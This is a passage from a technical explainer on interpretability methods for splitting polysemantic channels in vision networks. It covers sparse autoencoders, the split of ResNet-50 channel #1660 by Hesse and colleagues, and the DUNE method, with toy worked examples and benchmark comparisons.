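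About 40% of the norm (length) of the mixed4c feature in this circuit lay in the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 channels. Bozoukov does not specify whether this figure compares lengths or squared lengths, which affects how strongly it suggests that the branches are specialised. If it compares squared lengths, 40% is a lot, because a direction spread evenly over all channels would have 12.5% of its squared length in that branch. If it compares lengths without squaring them, the even share would be about 35%, and 40% would be hardly remarkable.

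Researchers have since applied SAEs to newer convolutional networks. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on the spatial activations of the last stage of a ConvNeXt that classifies aircraft.

### From features back to a kernel's weights

An SAE splits the activation of channel 359 into left and right curves, but its dictionary contains no kernel weights, so it does not show which weights respond to which curves. Showing this requires an SAE for the layer below, whose channels are the kernel's inputs.

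If feature m of the lower layer has the direction dₘ, its effect on the kernel at position (i, j) of the window is

V(i, j, m) = Σ w(i, j, c) · dₘ(c)

where the sum runs over the input channels c. The kernel's pre-activation is then approximately a constant plus the sum of V(i, j, m) · fₘ(x + i, y + j) over all features and all positions in the window. For the 5×5 kernels of InceptionV1, which have a bottleneck before them, the expanded weights take the place of w and bring the same error from the ReLU they leave out.

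In this formula, the SAE describes each position separately, and the kernel combines the descriptions of neighbouring positions. In a car detector, V would be large along the top of a window feature's grid and along the bottom of a wheel feature's grid. These grids are easier to label than slices for polysemantic channels, but there are more of them. With an expansion factor of 16, a 3×3 kernel with 512 input channels has 73,728 values of V, 16 times its number of weights. But if the SAE is k-sparse with k = 32, any one patch uses at most 9 × 32 = 288 of them.

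The dog-and-car kernel from the first section has the weights (1, 2, 2, 1, 1) for fur, snouts, wheels, windows and contrast. Suppose an SAE trained on its inputs finds a dog feature with the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0, 0), a car feature with the direction (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0), and a feature for contrast alone. The values of V are then 2 for dogs, 2 for cars and 1 for contrast, and they describe the kernel much more clearly than its five weights do.

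Turning this description into separate kernels takes another step. Because the three directions are at right angles, one can multiply each by its value of V to get a part of the kernel:

| | Fur | Snout | Wheel | Window | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog part | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car part | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Contrast part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |
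| Original kernel | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The remainder gives 0 for all three features, so the features provide no reason to assign it to any particular part. The remainder still matters for a close-up of a snout, where the dog part alone gives 1.2 per unit of snout and the original kernel gives 2. In real dictionaries the directions overlap, so the calculation also has to correct for the overlap.

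One can also calculate the connection from a feature in one layer to a feature in the next. Bozoukov quotes a formula for this from Olah and colleagues, n₁Wn₂ᵀ, which multiplies the weights between the two layers by a direction in each. An SAE has two candidates for each direction, the decoder's dᵢ and the encoder's eᵢ. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) explains that the decoder corresponds to the directions in which a network encodes concepts, and the encoder to the directions that read them out. It is therefore natural to use dᵢ for the earlier feature and eᵢ for the later one. The result again ignores the ReLU between the layers. Bozoukov describes a second method that includes the ReLU, in which one removes the earlier feature's activation vector, finds the vector in the next layer that changes most, and looks for the feature closest to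 that vector.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE that explains most of a layer's activity may still miss things the network uses. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained a k-sparse autoencoder with 50,000 features on the middle layer of a language model with 3 billion parameters. It explained 86.4% of the variance, so the error was still about 37% as long as the typical deviation from the mean (the square root of 0.136). Replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction changed the model's predicted probabilities about three times as much, measured by KL divergence, as adding a random error of comparable size.

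To address this, Claflin trains the SAE together with a second component that uses combinations of the SAE's features to predict what the SAE misses. This cut the reconstruction error by 41% and the excess change in predictions by about half. The linear part of the new component alone could achieve nearly all of the second reduction, which suggests that much of the problem was the original SAE's limited capacity. The experiment used a language model, so the figures may differ for InceptionV1.

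For a single kernel, the error in the pre-activation is the kernel's weights times the part of the input that the SAE missed. If the SAE underestimates the snout channel by 0.5, the toy kernel's reconstructed output is too low by 1. An explicit split can avoid this error by using SAE features only to decide how to divide the weights. The parts can then still add up to the original kernel, and the SAE's errors would only make them less well separated.

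### Features that are still mixed

Claflin also argues that SAEs consistently fail to eliminate polysemantic features. He suggests that a network may use one direction both to identify concepts and to compute something about their combination. Gorton's extra double-curve feature could be a small example of this failure, though its cause may be different.

The L1 penalty can itself cause an SAE to mix features. If two orthogonal features usually occur together with strengths of 3 and 4, the penalty is 7λ for two separate directions but only 5λ for one combined direction. An SAE may therefore merge fur with snouts. The penalty favors merging dogs with cars much less, because one patch rarely contains both. SAEs should therefore be best at separating the unrelated features that make a kernel polysemantic, as long as λ and the dictionary size are reasonable.

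Evaluations of sparse autoencoders on vision models have been fairly positive. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports valid and interpretable features in its new tests. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond example images by manipulating a feature's decoder direction to test how the feature affects the model.

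### Different dictionaries from different runs

SAE training starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same layer can learn different features. If they split a kernel into different sets of features, it is hard to say that either set is the right one.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, reply that such differences are natural when a concept varies continuously. Suppose one SAE divides the orientations of a curve among eight features centred on 0°, 45°, 90° and so on, and another centres its features on 22.5°, 67.5° and so on. Every feature is different, but both SAEs cover the full range of orientations equally well. They conclude that researchers should look for groups of features that together describe one concept. Their method finds these groups from how often features activate together or exclude each other.

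They found that SAEs in real networks mix two ways of representing such a concept. A few shared features can act as coordinates for the whole concept, or many specialised ones can each cover a small region. Goodfire, where many of the researchers work, gives the example of temperature in a language model in its companion article *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* One feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, so each label is correct but describes only part of the range. For the curve detectors, Gorton's *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) offers a related solution. Its method learns one dictionary across transformed versions of the same images, such as rotated ones, and on mixed3b this sorted the features into interpretable families.

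Continuous concepts could also use up dictionary entries, leaving fewer for other concepts. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, one common continuous feature took up so many entries that an SAE with 100 million of them covered only 3 million features. They leave open whether this happens in practice. When they varied a toy feature's strength as well as its angle, which may be more realistic, the SAEs soon stopped adding entries for it.

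The reply from Bhalla and colleagues works well for continuous features such as orientation or temperature, but dogs and cars do not lie on a continuum. If one SAE yielded separate dog and car features for a kernel's inputs and another did not, a difference in tiling would not explain it. Gorton's three SAEs for mixed3b are mildly reassuring, since all of them contained recognisable versions of the left, right and double curves despite their different settings.

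## Rewriting one ResNet-50 kernel as two: digital clocks and cauliflowers

Channel #1660 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 responds to digital clocks and to cauliflowers. In a short paper for a computer vision workshop in June 2025, Hesse and colleagues replaced it with two channels, one for each. This changes the network itself, unlike the virtual split by Dreyer and colleagues. The method needs images with class labels, but it doesn't need a learned dictionary as a sparse autoencoder does.

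### Channels that matter to two classes

To find polysemantic channels, Hesse and colleagues start with the scores ResNet-50 gives each image for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For an image of a clock, they calculate how much each channel contributes to the "digital clock" score. They multiply the channel's value at every position by the score's derivative with respect to that value, add up the products, and divide by the total for all channels. A channel is relevant for a class if its share exceeds 0.03 in more than 75% of the class's training images.

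After the last block, ResNet-50 averages each channel over the image, and each class score is a weighted sum of these averages. Suppose a channel averages 1.5 on a clock image and its weight for "digital clock" is 0.4. The channel then contributes 0.6 to the score. If all channels together contribute 15, this channel's share is 0.04, which is enough.

This threshold is about 60 times an equal share among the 2,048 channels, which would be about 0.0005. Unless some contributions are negative, at most 33 channels can pass in any one image. A channel that responds strongly to cauliflowers but has little weight in the score for "cauliflower" does not pass, even though it could well be polysemantic.

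Channels relevant to at least two classes are candidates for splitting, but some of them have only one meaning. For example, two dog breeds can share a channel for fur.

### The definition of γ-polysemanticity

To separate these cases, the method compares how the two classes excite the channel. For each class, it calculates an average relevance vector (ARV), which is the contribution vector from the first section, summed over all positions in an image and averaged over the class's training images. For a 1×1 kernel, ignoring the ReLU, the entry for input channel i is

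ARVᵢ(t) = wᵢ · mᵢ(t)

where wᵢ is the weight and mᵢ(t) is the average, over images of class t, of the input channel's total value.

A channel relevant for two classes is γ-polysemantic for the concepts it detects in them if the cosine similarity of the two ARVs is below a threshold γ. Hesse and colleagues set γ to 0.5. The toy kernel for dogs and cars, with a similarity of 1/9, easily qualifies. Channel #1660 has a similarity of 0.47 for clocks and cauliflowers, so it qualifies at 0.5 but would not at 0.45.

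A similarity of 0.47 means the two classes have quite a lot in common. Suppose two vectors of equal length each consist of a shared part and a part of their own, with all three parts at right angles to each other. At a similarity of 0.47, the shared part would make up 47% of each vector's squared length. In the toy kernel, the shared contrast entry makes up 11%.

Hesse and colleagues based the 0.5 threshold on WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. For every pair of classes that shared a relevant channel, they plotted the WordNet similarity of the class names against the similarity of the ARVs. Almost all pairs with an ARV similarity below 0.5 had very low WordNet similarity, so few were as closely related as two breeds of dog. This supports the threshold only indirectly, because two classes with unrelated names can still look alike in some respect. They also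 picked the other two thresholds, 0.03 and 75%, by hand.

### Three copies of one kernel

The split inserts a new layer in front of the polysemantic channel. This layer holds three copies of the kernel, and the old channel now adds two of their outputs and subtracts the third. For the toy kernel, I call the copies the dog copy, the car copy and the residual.

The rule for removing weights compares the two ARVs through a factor ρ between 0 and 1. The weight for input channel i leaves the dog copy if

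ρ · ARVᵢ(car) > ARVᵢ(dog)

and it leaves the car copy if the same holds with dog and car exchanged. The residual loses both sets of weights and keeps only the shared ones. Suppose the snout channel has a relevance of 2 for dogs and, because of wing mirrors, 0.8 for cars. With ρ = 0.5, the weight leaves the car copy, since 1 is more than 0.8. With ρ = 0.3 it stays in all three copies, since 0.6 is less than 0.8.

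Every original weight w then reappears in the total:

- A weight that only the dog copy keeps gives w + 0 − 0 = w.
- A weight that only the car copy keeps gives 0 + w − 0 = w.
- A shared weight gives w + w − w = w.

In the toy kernel, only the weight for contrast is shared:

| | Fur | Snout | Wheel | Window | Contrast | Output on dog patch | Output on car patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
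| Dog copy | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Car copy | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Residual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog + car − residual | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The total is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 on the dog patch and 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 on the patch with a dog at a car window. Both match the original values.

One could instead put the dog weights, the car weights and the shared weights into three channels and add them up. The outputs on the dog patch would then be 4, 0 and 1. This separates dogs from cars more cleanly, but no single channel reproduces the original response of 5. With the subtraction, the dog copy reproduces it but also gives a response of 1 to cars.

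The method chooses ρ for each channel by trying different values on the training images and keeping the one that makes each new channel respond most strongly to its own class relative to the other new channel. To do this, it maximises an average of ratios, which a few images can dominate. If 99 images have a ratio of 2 and one has a ratio of 500 because the other channel barely responds to it, that one image contributes over 70% of the average.

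### Weights that inhibit the channel

Negative weights make the split less tidy. Suppose the toy kernel has a sixth input, for grass, with a weight of −2. Grass has a value of 1 on the dog patch and 0 on the car patch, so the kernel's output for the dog falls from 5 to 3. The relevance of grass is −2 for dogs and 0 for cars. By the rule above, the weight is removed from the dog copy and kept in the car copy, although grass appears only with the dog. On the dog patch, the dog copy gives 5, the car copy gives −1 and the residual gives 1. Subtracting the residual from the sum of the copies still gives the correct total (5 − 1 − 1 = 3), but the dog copy responds at 167% of the original and the car copy at −33%.

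A shared negative weight is a more serious problem. If an input contributes −1 on both patches and ρ is 0.5, the rule compares −0.5 with −1 in both directions, and the condition holds each time. The weight is then missing from the dog copy, the car copy and the residual, so the total is too high by 1. This cannot happen when both relevances are positive or when ρ is 1. *DUNE* later avoided the problem by comparing absolute values. Hesse and colleagues present their split as lossless but report no measurement of the network's outputs or accuracy before and after it.

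### Where the kernel sits in ResNet-50

The kernel behind channel #1660 is small. Each ResNet-50 block has three convolutions, and PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* shows that the last is a 1×1 convolution. In the final block, this convolution has 512 input channels and 2,048 output channels. The kernel therefore has 512 weights and no spatial pattern, and the three copies have at most 1,536 weights in total.

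The network applies batch normalisation to this convolution's output, adds the block's input (the skip connection), and then applies the ReLU. Hesse and colleagues used PyTorch's pretrained weights, but they don't explain in the paper or its supplement how the split handles these three steps.

Batch normalisation is not a problem, because one can fold it into the weights and bias of every copy. A bias t that appears in all three copies counts only once in the result, since t + t − t = t.

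As in any lossless split, the ReLU has to come after the sum. The published averages include negative activations, which a ReLU would have set to zero, so the new channels probably have no ReLU of their own.

The skip connection limits what the split can achieve, because it adds the previous block's value for channel #1660, which comes from other kernels. The last stage of ResNet-50 has three blocks, and four kernels contribute to this channel: the final convolution of each block and one on the first block's shortcut. Splitting the last block's kernel doesn't change the other three. If their combined output already mixes clocks and cauliflowers, that mixture is either left out of the new channels or added to each of them.

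### Clocks with a trace of cauliflower

To test the split of #1660, Hesse and colleagues ran validation images of clocks and cauliflowers through both versions of the network and plotted smoothed histograms of the activations. For clocks, the histogram of the clock channel closely followed that of the original channel, and the cauliflower channel was mostly inactive. For cauliflowers, the cauliflower channel closely followed the original, and the clock channel was mostly inactive.

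The clock channel and the original channel probably agree on each image. Their similar histograms don't show this on their own, but the clock, cauliflower and residual outputs have to add up to the original. If the cauliflower and residual outputs are both close to zero on an image, the clock output has to be close to the original value.

Hesse and colleagues also made feature visualisations with MACO, which fixes the strength of an image's coarse and fine patterns and optimises only their positions. The picture for the original channel contains both cauliflower patterns and parts of digital clocks. The pictures for the new channels show the two concepts more separately, which is the practical advantage of an explicit split. Faint cauliflower patterns remain in the clock picture. They suggest this may be because the two channels still share some weights. In the toy kernel, the equivalent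 would be the contrast weight, through which the dog copy still responds to cars.

The photographs shown beside these pictures are weaker evidence. Hesse and colleagues picked six patches from the 16 images with the strongest activations, representing both classes equally wherever both occurred. The even mixture of clocks and cauliflowers for the original channel is therefore partly a result of how they chose the patches.

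### Averages that do not quite add up

The same test on every channel in the layer with γ-polysemanticity gave similar results. For each image, Hesse and colleagues divided the activation of each new channel by that of the original. They left out images where the original channel's share of the class score was 0.03 or less, because the concept may be missing from them. On images of its own concept, the first new channel averaged 114% of the original activation and the second averaged 125%. On images of the other concept, the averages were −9% and −21%. The residual was close to 0.

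The paper is inconsistent about which channel has −9% and which has −21%. Its table and its text give different versions:

| | First channel | Second channel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1, according to the table | 114% | −9% | 105% |
| Concept 2, according to the table | −21% | 125% | 104% |
| Concept 1, according to the text | 114% | −21% | 93% |
| Concept 2, according to the text | −9% | 125% | 116% |

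In a lossless split, the sum of the two channels minus the residual must equal 100% on every image, and so on average. With a residual near 0, the table's version comes closer to 100%, so the text probably swaps the two numbers. That still leaves 4 or 5 percentage points unexplained. Shared negative weights that drop out of all three copies, or a negative bias that the new channels lack, would push the sum above 100%, but the published figures don't show which, if either, is the cause.

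Either way, the separation is good on average. The values above 100% and below 0 resemble the grass example, where an inhibiting input ended up in the wrong copy. The paper doesn't give the number of channels tested or the spread between them, which would make the results more informative, especially for the residual. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the residual carries too little information to need its own explanation, but an average near 0 can also come from large positive and negative values that cancel. *DUNE* lists the uninterpretable residual as one of the method's drawbacks.

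### Meanings without a class

All these measurements use images from the two classes that defined the split, so they would not reveal a third meaning copied into both new channels. Suppose the toy kernel also has a weight of 1 for an owl channel, which is 0 on dogs and cars. Its relevance is 0 for both classes, so the weight is shared. On a patch with an owl value of 5 and nothing else, the dog copy, the car copy and the residual all give 5. The total is correct, but both new channels respond to owls as strongly as the original did.

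For channels with more than two concepts, Hesse and colleagues propose treating two at a time and expect that one could apply the method repeatedly, but they have not tested this. It would also require choosing pairs. If a channel is relevant for 20 dog breeds and one kind of car, there are 20 dog-car pairs, and each can give a different split. In a split based on beagles and cars, an input that responds only to pugs would count as shared.

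The labels also restrict the search in other ways. A channel that responds to grass and to brick walls has two meanings, but neither is an ImageNet class. A class can also contain several concepts, so a channel that is relevant for "digital clock" might respond to the glowing digits or to the bedside table, and one has to look at the photographs and visualisations to tell which. *DUNE* needs no labels because it groups the contribution vectors of individual responses.

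### Relevance summed over the whole image

The ARVs don't record where in the image an input was active. For a standard 224×224 image, the last layer of ResNet-50 has a 7×7 grid of positions. Suppose a cauliflower covers 4 of the 49 positions, where an input channel for cauliflower has the value 5, and a channel for tablecloths has the value 1 at the other 45. With equal weights, their totals are 20 and 45, so the tablecloth channel gets more than twice the relevance. This calculation leaves out the ReLU, which would exclude positions where the channel's final output is zero. Some of the difference between the ARVs for clocks and cauliflowers could still come from typical backgrounds.

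Kernels larger than #1660, which has a single position, pose another difficulty. A 3×3 kernel has nine weights for each input channel, but the ARV has only one entry per channel. Before the ReLU and away from the image's edges, that entry is the sum of the nine weights, multiplied by the channel's total value. In the simplified car detector from the section on InceptionV1, the nine weights for windows add up to 0, so the window channel would have no relevance for any image, even though it helps the kernel recognise cars. Calculating relevance only at the position where the kernel responds most would avoid this cancellation.

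The rule also keeps or removes all nine weights together. If a kernel uses round shapes at the top to detect clock towers and round shapes at the bottom to detect wheels, both concepts depend on the same input channel, so splitting by input channel cannot separate them. Hesse and colleagues say they could have used earlier layers but chose the last one for simplicity and because they suspect its more meaningful concepts are easier to separate. Their results therefore apply to 1×1 kernels at the end of one network, and they describe the work as a proof of concept.

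## Splitting units without any change to the network's output

A group that includes Hesse has since developed DUNE, whose clustering step came up in the section on virtual splits. Unlike the split of channel #1660, it needs no class labels, divides a unit into as many parts as the clustering finds, and leaves no residual. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs*, claim that the method makes a network's units easier to interpret at no cost in performance. (An earlier version of the paper calls it ELUDe.)

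### From responses to clusters

For each unit, DUNE collects the k positions in a dataset where the unit responds most strongly and calculates the contribution vector at each position. It then divides each vector by its length. For the dog-and-car kernel from the first section, the dog's vector (2, 2, 0, 0, 1) has length 3 and becomes (0.67, 0.67, 0, 0, 0.33). A patch with the same mix of inputs at twice the strength gives the same result, so the clustering depends on which inputs excite the unit, not on how strongly. Dividing by length also gives faint responses the same weight as strong ones.

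HDBSCAN then finds dense groups among the vectors by tracking how groups of neighbouring points split as the required density rises. In DUNE's default setting, it keeps the smallest groups at the end of this process, as long as they have at least 1,000 members. With k = 400,000, a concept therefore needs at least 0.25% of the collected responses to get its own part. HDBSCAN also gives each point in a group a probability of belonging to it.

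In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues criticise earlier clustering methods for fixing the number of clusters. DUNE lets the number of parts vary between units, but the average depends partly on the chosen settings. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted k and the minimum group size so that the total number of parts roughly matched the size of the dictionaries in their comparison. On one layer, k = 60,000 gave about four parts per unit and k = 400,000 gave about eight. Lowering the minimum group size to 750 raised the average to about 11.

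Finally, DUNE computes each cluster's representative by averaging the cluster's vectors, giving more weight to the more certain members, and rescaling the average to length 1.

### Dividing the weights

Each cluster becomes a new unit, called a subunit, with its own share of the original weights. For every input, DUNE compares the absolute values of that input's entries in the representatives. A set of clusters wins the input if

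ρ · (smallest entry in the set) > largest entry outside the set

where the margin ρ lies between 0 and 1. The winners divide the input's weight equally. If there is no winner, all the subunits divide it equally.

In the toy kernel, the entries for fur are 0.67 for dogs and 0 for cars, so the dog subunit gets the whole fur weight. The entries for contrast are 0.33 for both, so each subunit gets half the contrast weight. The result is the split from the first section, (1, 2, 0, 0, ½) and (0, 0, 2, 1, ½). On the dog patch, the subunits give 4.5 and 0.5, and no subtraction is needed, unlike in the three-copy construction of Hesse and colleagues.

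With more than two clusters, some can win together. Suppose the entries for fur are 0.6 for dogs, 0.5 for cats and 0.1 for cars, and ρ is 0.5. Dogs do not win alone, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 for cats. Dogs and cats win together, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is more than the 0.1 for cars. Dogs and cats then each get half the weight.

Comparing absolute values also gives a more sensible result for inputs that inhibit the unit. In the earlier example, grass has a weight of −2 and appears only with the dog. The three-copy method left this weight with the car, whereas DUNE assigns it to the dog subunit. On the dog patch with grass, the subunits then output 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to the correct total of 3.

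The bias also has to be divided. DUNE calculates what fraction of each input's weight a subunit received, averages these fractions over all inputs, and gives the subunit that share of the bias. In the toy kernel, the dog subunit's fractions are 1, 1, 0, 0 and ½, so it gets half the bias. The rule treats all inputs as equally important, but this doesn't affect which images activate a subunit most, because the bias only shifts its output by a constant.

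The margin rule depends only on the ratio between entries, which can be a problem for inputs that hardly matter to any cluster. The owl channel from the previous section, for example, has a weight of 1, and owls might be too rare to form a cluster. If the owl entry is then exactly 0 for both dogs and cars, each subunit gets half the weight, and an owl value of 5 excites each by 2.5. But if a stray owl in one dog photograph makes the entry 0.001 for dogs and leaves it at 0 for cars, the dog subunit gets the whole weight, and the same owl value excites it by 5. In a unit with thousands of inputs, many entries are probably this small.

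DUNE chooses ρ separately for each unit by trying 20 values from 0.05 to 1 and keeping the one that best separates the subunits' activations on their own clusters. In a test on 673 units, choosing ρ this way made little difference. Every fixed value from 0.05 to 0.60 scored slightly higher on coherence (explained below) than the automatic choice, though the gap was close to the variation between samples. The automatic choice did slightly better on a second measure. The exact margin therefore seems to matter less than the clusters.

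### Any partition is lossless

After the split, the rest of the network receives the same values as before, apart from rounding. As the first section showed, this is true of any parts that add up to the original kernel. Suppose someone divides the toy kernel into (1, 0, 2, 0, 0.3) and (0, 2, 0, 1, 0.7), which puts fur with wheels and snouts with windows:

| | Dog patch | Car patch |
|---|---|---|
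| Fur and wheels | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Snouts and windows | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

The split leaves the network's output unchanged, but neither part distinguishes dogs from cars. Randomly assigning the weights to the parts would also preserve the output, as would replacing the kernel with eight copies, each with one eighth of every original weight.

A sparse autoencoder can be lossless in the same sense if one adds back its reconstruction error as an extra part. This at least keeps the unexplained remainder in one place. In DUNE, whatever the clusters fail to explain is spread over the subunits, like the owl weight, and the accuracy column doesn't measure how much there is.

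Comparing accuracy before and after the split can therefore reveal errors in the code but not how interpretable the parts are. In their tests of different settings, Bağcı and colleagues note that accuracy and reconstruction are exact whatever the clustering. The case for DUNE depends on separate measurements of its subunits' interpretability.

### The comparison on DINOv2

The main test uses DINOv2-B/14, a transformer trained on unlabeled photographs. It divides an image into patches and keeps a vector for each. The layer under study has 768 units, and each computes a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs. Because the weights are the same for every patch, each unit works like a 1×1 kernel with 3,072 input channels.

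DUNE turned the 768 units into about 6,100 subunits, an expansion factor of 8. It was compared with methods including seven kinds of sparse autoencoder, a transcoder (a related model that predicts a layer's output from its input), and two matrix factorisations, principal component analysis (PCA) and semi-NMF. PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and semi-NMF approximates the activations as sums of learned directions with non-negative strengths. All the methods found their features using ImageNet's training photographs and were evaluated on its validation photographs.

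The coherence score measures how similar a unit's top 100 images are. Each image is represented by DINOv2's vector at the position where the unit responded most, and the score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of these vectors, with more weight on stronger responses. If two dogs or two cars have a similarity of 0.8, and a dog and a car have a similarity of 0.2, then with equal weights a unit whose top images are all dogs scores 80%, and a unit with 50 dogs and 50 cars scores about 50%. DUNE scored 64.85%, the best baseline (an autoencoder called matching pursuit) scored 56.92%, and the unsplit units scored 36.2%.

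A second measure, SIM@1, tests how well one concept predicts a unit's activation. A model that matches images with text helps to choose the best single concept for the unit, such as "dog". A larger such model then estimates how strongly that concept is present in images not used to choose it. The score is the correlation between the activations predicted from these estimates and the unit's real activations. DUNE's lead on this measure was small, at 34.09% against 33.01% for the best baseline, and its score varied by 0.85 between samples of the data. A correlation of 0.34 means that a single concept accounts for only about 12% of the variance in a typical subunit's activation, but that is still about ten times as much as in an unsplit unit, whose correlation was 0.105.

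For the LLM ranking, three AI models that can read images compared two grids, each showing the nine images that most strongly activate one unit, and decided by majority vote which grid was more coherent. Each pair appeared twice with the sides swapped, to offset any bias toward one side. DUNE won 66.9% of its comparisons and came second of the 12 entries, behind semi-NMF with 78.1%. The unsplit units won 42.8%. The nine images cover only a unit's strongest activations, so a subunit with coherent top images could do well even if the images that activate it less strongly had little in common.

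To measure accuracy, the researchers fed the rebuilt activations to a classifier. DUNE reached 84.29% and the original network 84.3%, a difference that may be only rounding. Matching pursuit reached 82.86%. The JumpReLU autoencoder reached 84.27%, but its coherence score of 22.59% was lower than that of the unsplit units.

Bağcı and colleagues also divided each unit's weights into random groups, again with an expansion factor of 8. These groups had a coherence score of 35.71%, slightly below that of the unsplit units, and a SIM@1 of 13.42%, slightly above. DUNE's much higher scores on this layer must come from how it groups the weights. This is the best evidence in the paper that DUNE's subunits are more than an arbitrary division. The random split also shows that SIM@1 can rise by about three points from splitting alone.

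### The one convolutional network

ConvNeXtV2-Base, which alternates depthwise and pointwise convolutions, is the only convolutional network in the wider set of tests. DUNE split the last pointwise layer of its final stage, where each 1×1 kernel has 4,096 weights. The table compares the results with those for four transformers. Each "best" column gives the highest score of any competing method, and that method may differ between the two measures. The last column includes the unsplit units as an entry.

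| Network | Coherence: unsplit | Coherence: best other | Coherence: DUNE | SIM@1: unsplit | SIM@1: best other | SIM@1: DUNE | DUNE's LLM rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 9.94 | 30.43 | 32.66 | 18.2 | 32.97 | 18.53 | 4 of 6 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 36.2 | 56.92 | 64.85 | 10.49 | 33.01 | 34.09 | 2 of 12 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 30.06 | 61.41 | 65.86 | 10.10 | 37.23 | 30.24 | 3 of 6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 36.42 | 59.18 | 71.05 | 11.31 | 45.11 | 42.90 | 1 of 12 |
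| SigLIP2-B/16 | 34.97 | 55.70 | 67.98 | 12.43 | 22.81 | 24.04 | 2 of 6 |

On ConvNeXtV2, the top images of DUNE's subunits were much more alike than those of the original channels. But the subunits' activations were hardly any easier to predict from one concept. SIM@1 rose by 0.33 points, less than the three points that a random partition gained on DINOv2, and less than the variation between samples. Matching pursuit reached 32.97, so a larger gain was possible. DUNE also came below three of the four autoencoders in the LLM ranking.

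A possible explanation is that the subunits separate the strongest responses well and the weaker ones poorly. The coherence score uses only the top 100 images, while SIM@1 covers the whole range. A random partition of the same ConvNeXtV2 layer would help show how much of the rise in coherence comes from the clustering, but both published random partitions come from DINOv2-B/14.

The accuracy loss that DUNE avoids is also smallest on ConvNeXtV2. The four autoencoders reduced the network's accuracy from 86.74% to between 86.66% and 86.70%, a loss of at most 0.08 points, even though they failed to reconstruct 15% to 26% of the variance in its activations. A researcher who only wants to label features may accept that loss for a higher SIM@1, but one who wants to trace exactly how the network arrives at an output has more reason to prefer DUNE.

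DUNE ranked first with the AI judges in both of the layers before the last in DINOv2-B/14. Its coherence scores were about 70% in layer 10 and 64% in layer 11, against 37% and 31% for the unsplit units. Both layers are near the end of a 12-layer network, and the tests do not cover early layers, where channels respond to edges, colours and textures, or any of the older networks in which researchers first described polysemantic channels.

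### Settings that favour one score over another

The clustering settings affect the two numerical scores in opposite ways. Bağcı and colleagues varied them on DINOv2-B/14 with about four parts per unit. Apart from the random partition, the default had the highest coherence score (62.72%) and the lowest SIM@1 (28.64%) of all the settings in this series. Compressing the contribution vectors before clustering with UMAP, a method that maps data to fewer dimensions, lowered coherence to 54.24% and raised SIM@1 to 39.18%. Reducing the minimum group size from 1,000 to 100 lowered coherence to 58.01% and raised SIM@1 to 35.62%.

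Neither setting is clearly better. Larger and denser groups seem to produce subunits with very uniform top images, and smaller groups subunits that one word describes better across many images. The comparison with autoencoders also depends on the setting. At the smaller size, the default version of DUNE had a lower SIM@1 than all four autoencoders, which scored between 32.35% and 40.40%. The UMAP version would have beaten three of them.

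### Many parts for the same concept

DUNE splits each unit separately. If 50 units in a layer respond to dogs among other things, it can produce 50 dog subunits, whereas an autoencoder can use one dog feature for all of them. So 6,100 subunits may cover far fewer concepts than an autoencoder's dictionary of the same size.

Bağcı and colleagues suggest removing redundant subunits that are strongly correlated. This can be lossless only in special cases. If one dog subunit's output is always exactly twice another's, the network can compute the smaller output and double it to get the larger. If the two outputs only tend to rise and fall together, dropping one subunit introduces an error, as in an autoencoder.

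DUNE's subunits are also active almost all the time, because they have no ReLU of their own. Nearly all of the 6,100 have a nonzero value at every patch, while the autoencoders in the main comparison mostly use about 20 features per patch. In a unit with eight subunits, a dog might produce a value of 4 in the dog subunit and 0.3 in each of the other seven. Those seven add up to 2.1, about a third of the unit's total, though none of them has much to do with dogs.

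Some of the values are negative. In the grass example, the dog subunit gives −2 on a patch that contains only grass. This value is only one part of the sum, and another subunit may cancel it, so the −2 doesn't mean that the subunit detects grass or the opposite of a dog.

Such weak activity affected the results of an explanation test on Gemma 3 270M, a small language model. In the test, an AI model writes an explanation of a feature and uses it to predict where the feature is active. When "active" meant more than 1% of the feature's maximum, DUNE scored 75.9, below the best autoencoder's 80.7. When the cutoff was 25%, DUNE scored 85.5, the highest of any method at that cutoff. Its subunits are therefore easier to explain if one ignores their weak responses, but the sum is lossless only if it includes those responses.

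### Repeated runs

Unlike the autoencoders, DUNE has no random starting point. Bağcı and colleagues ran each method three times on the same DINOv2 data, paired the most similar features from different runs, and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. DUNE reached 91.66%, while the best learned baseline reached 86.85%. DUNE's score is below 100% because the clustering software makes slightly different rounding errors in each run, which can move a point into another cluster.

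This comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers matched DUNE's subunits only within the same original unit, while an autoencoder's features could be matched with any in the dictionary. All the runs also used the same images, so the test does not show whether DUNE would find the same subunits using a different set of photographs. That would be more relevant to whether the concepts belong to the network or to the sample.

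### Removing an object from a caption

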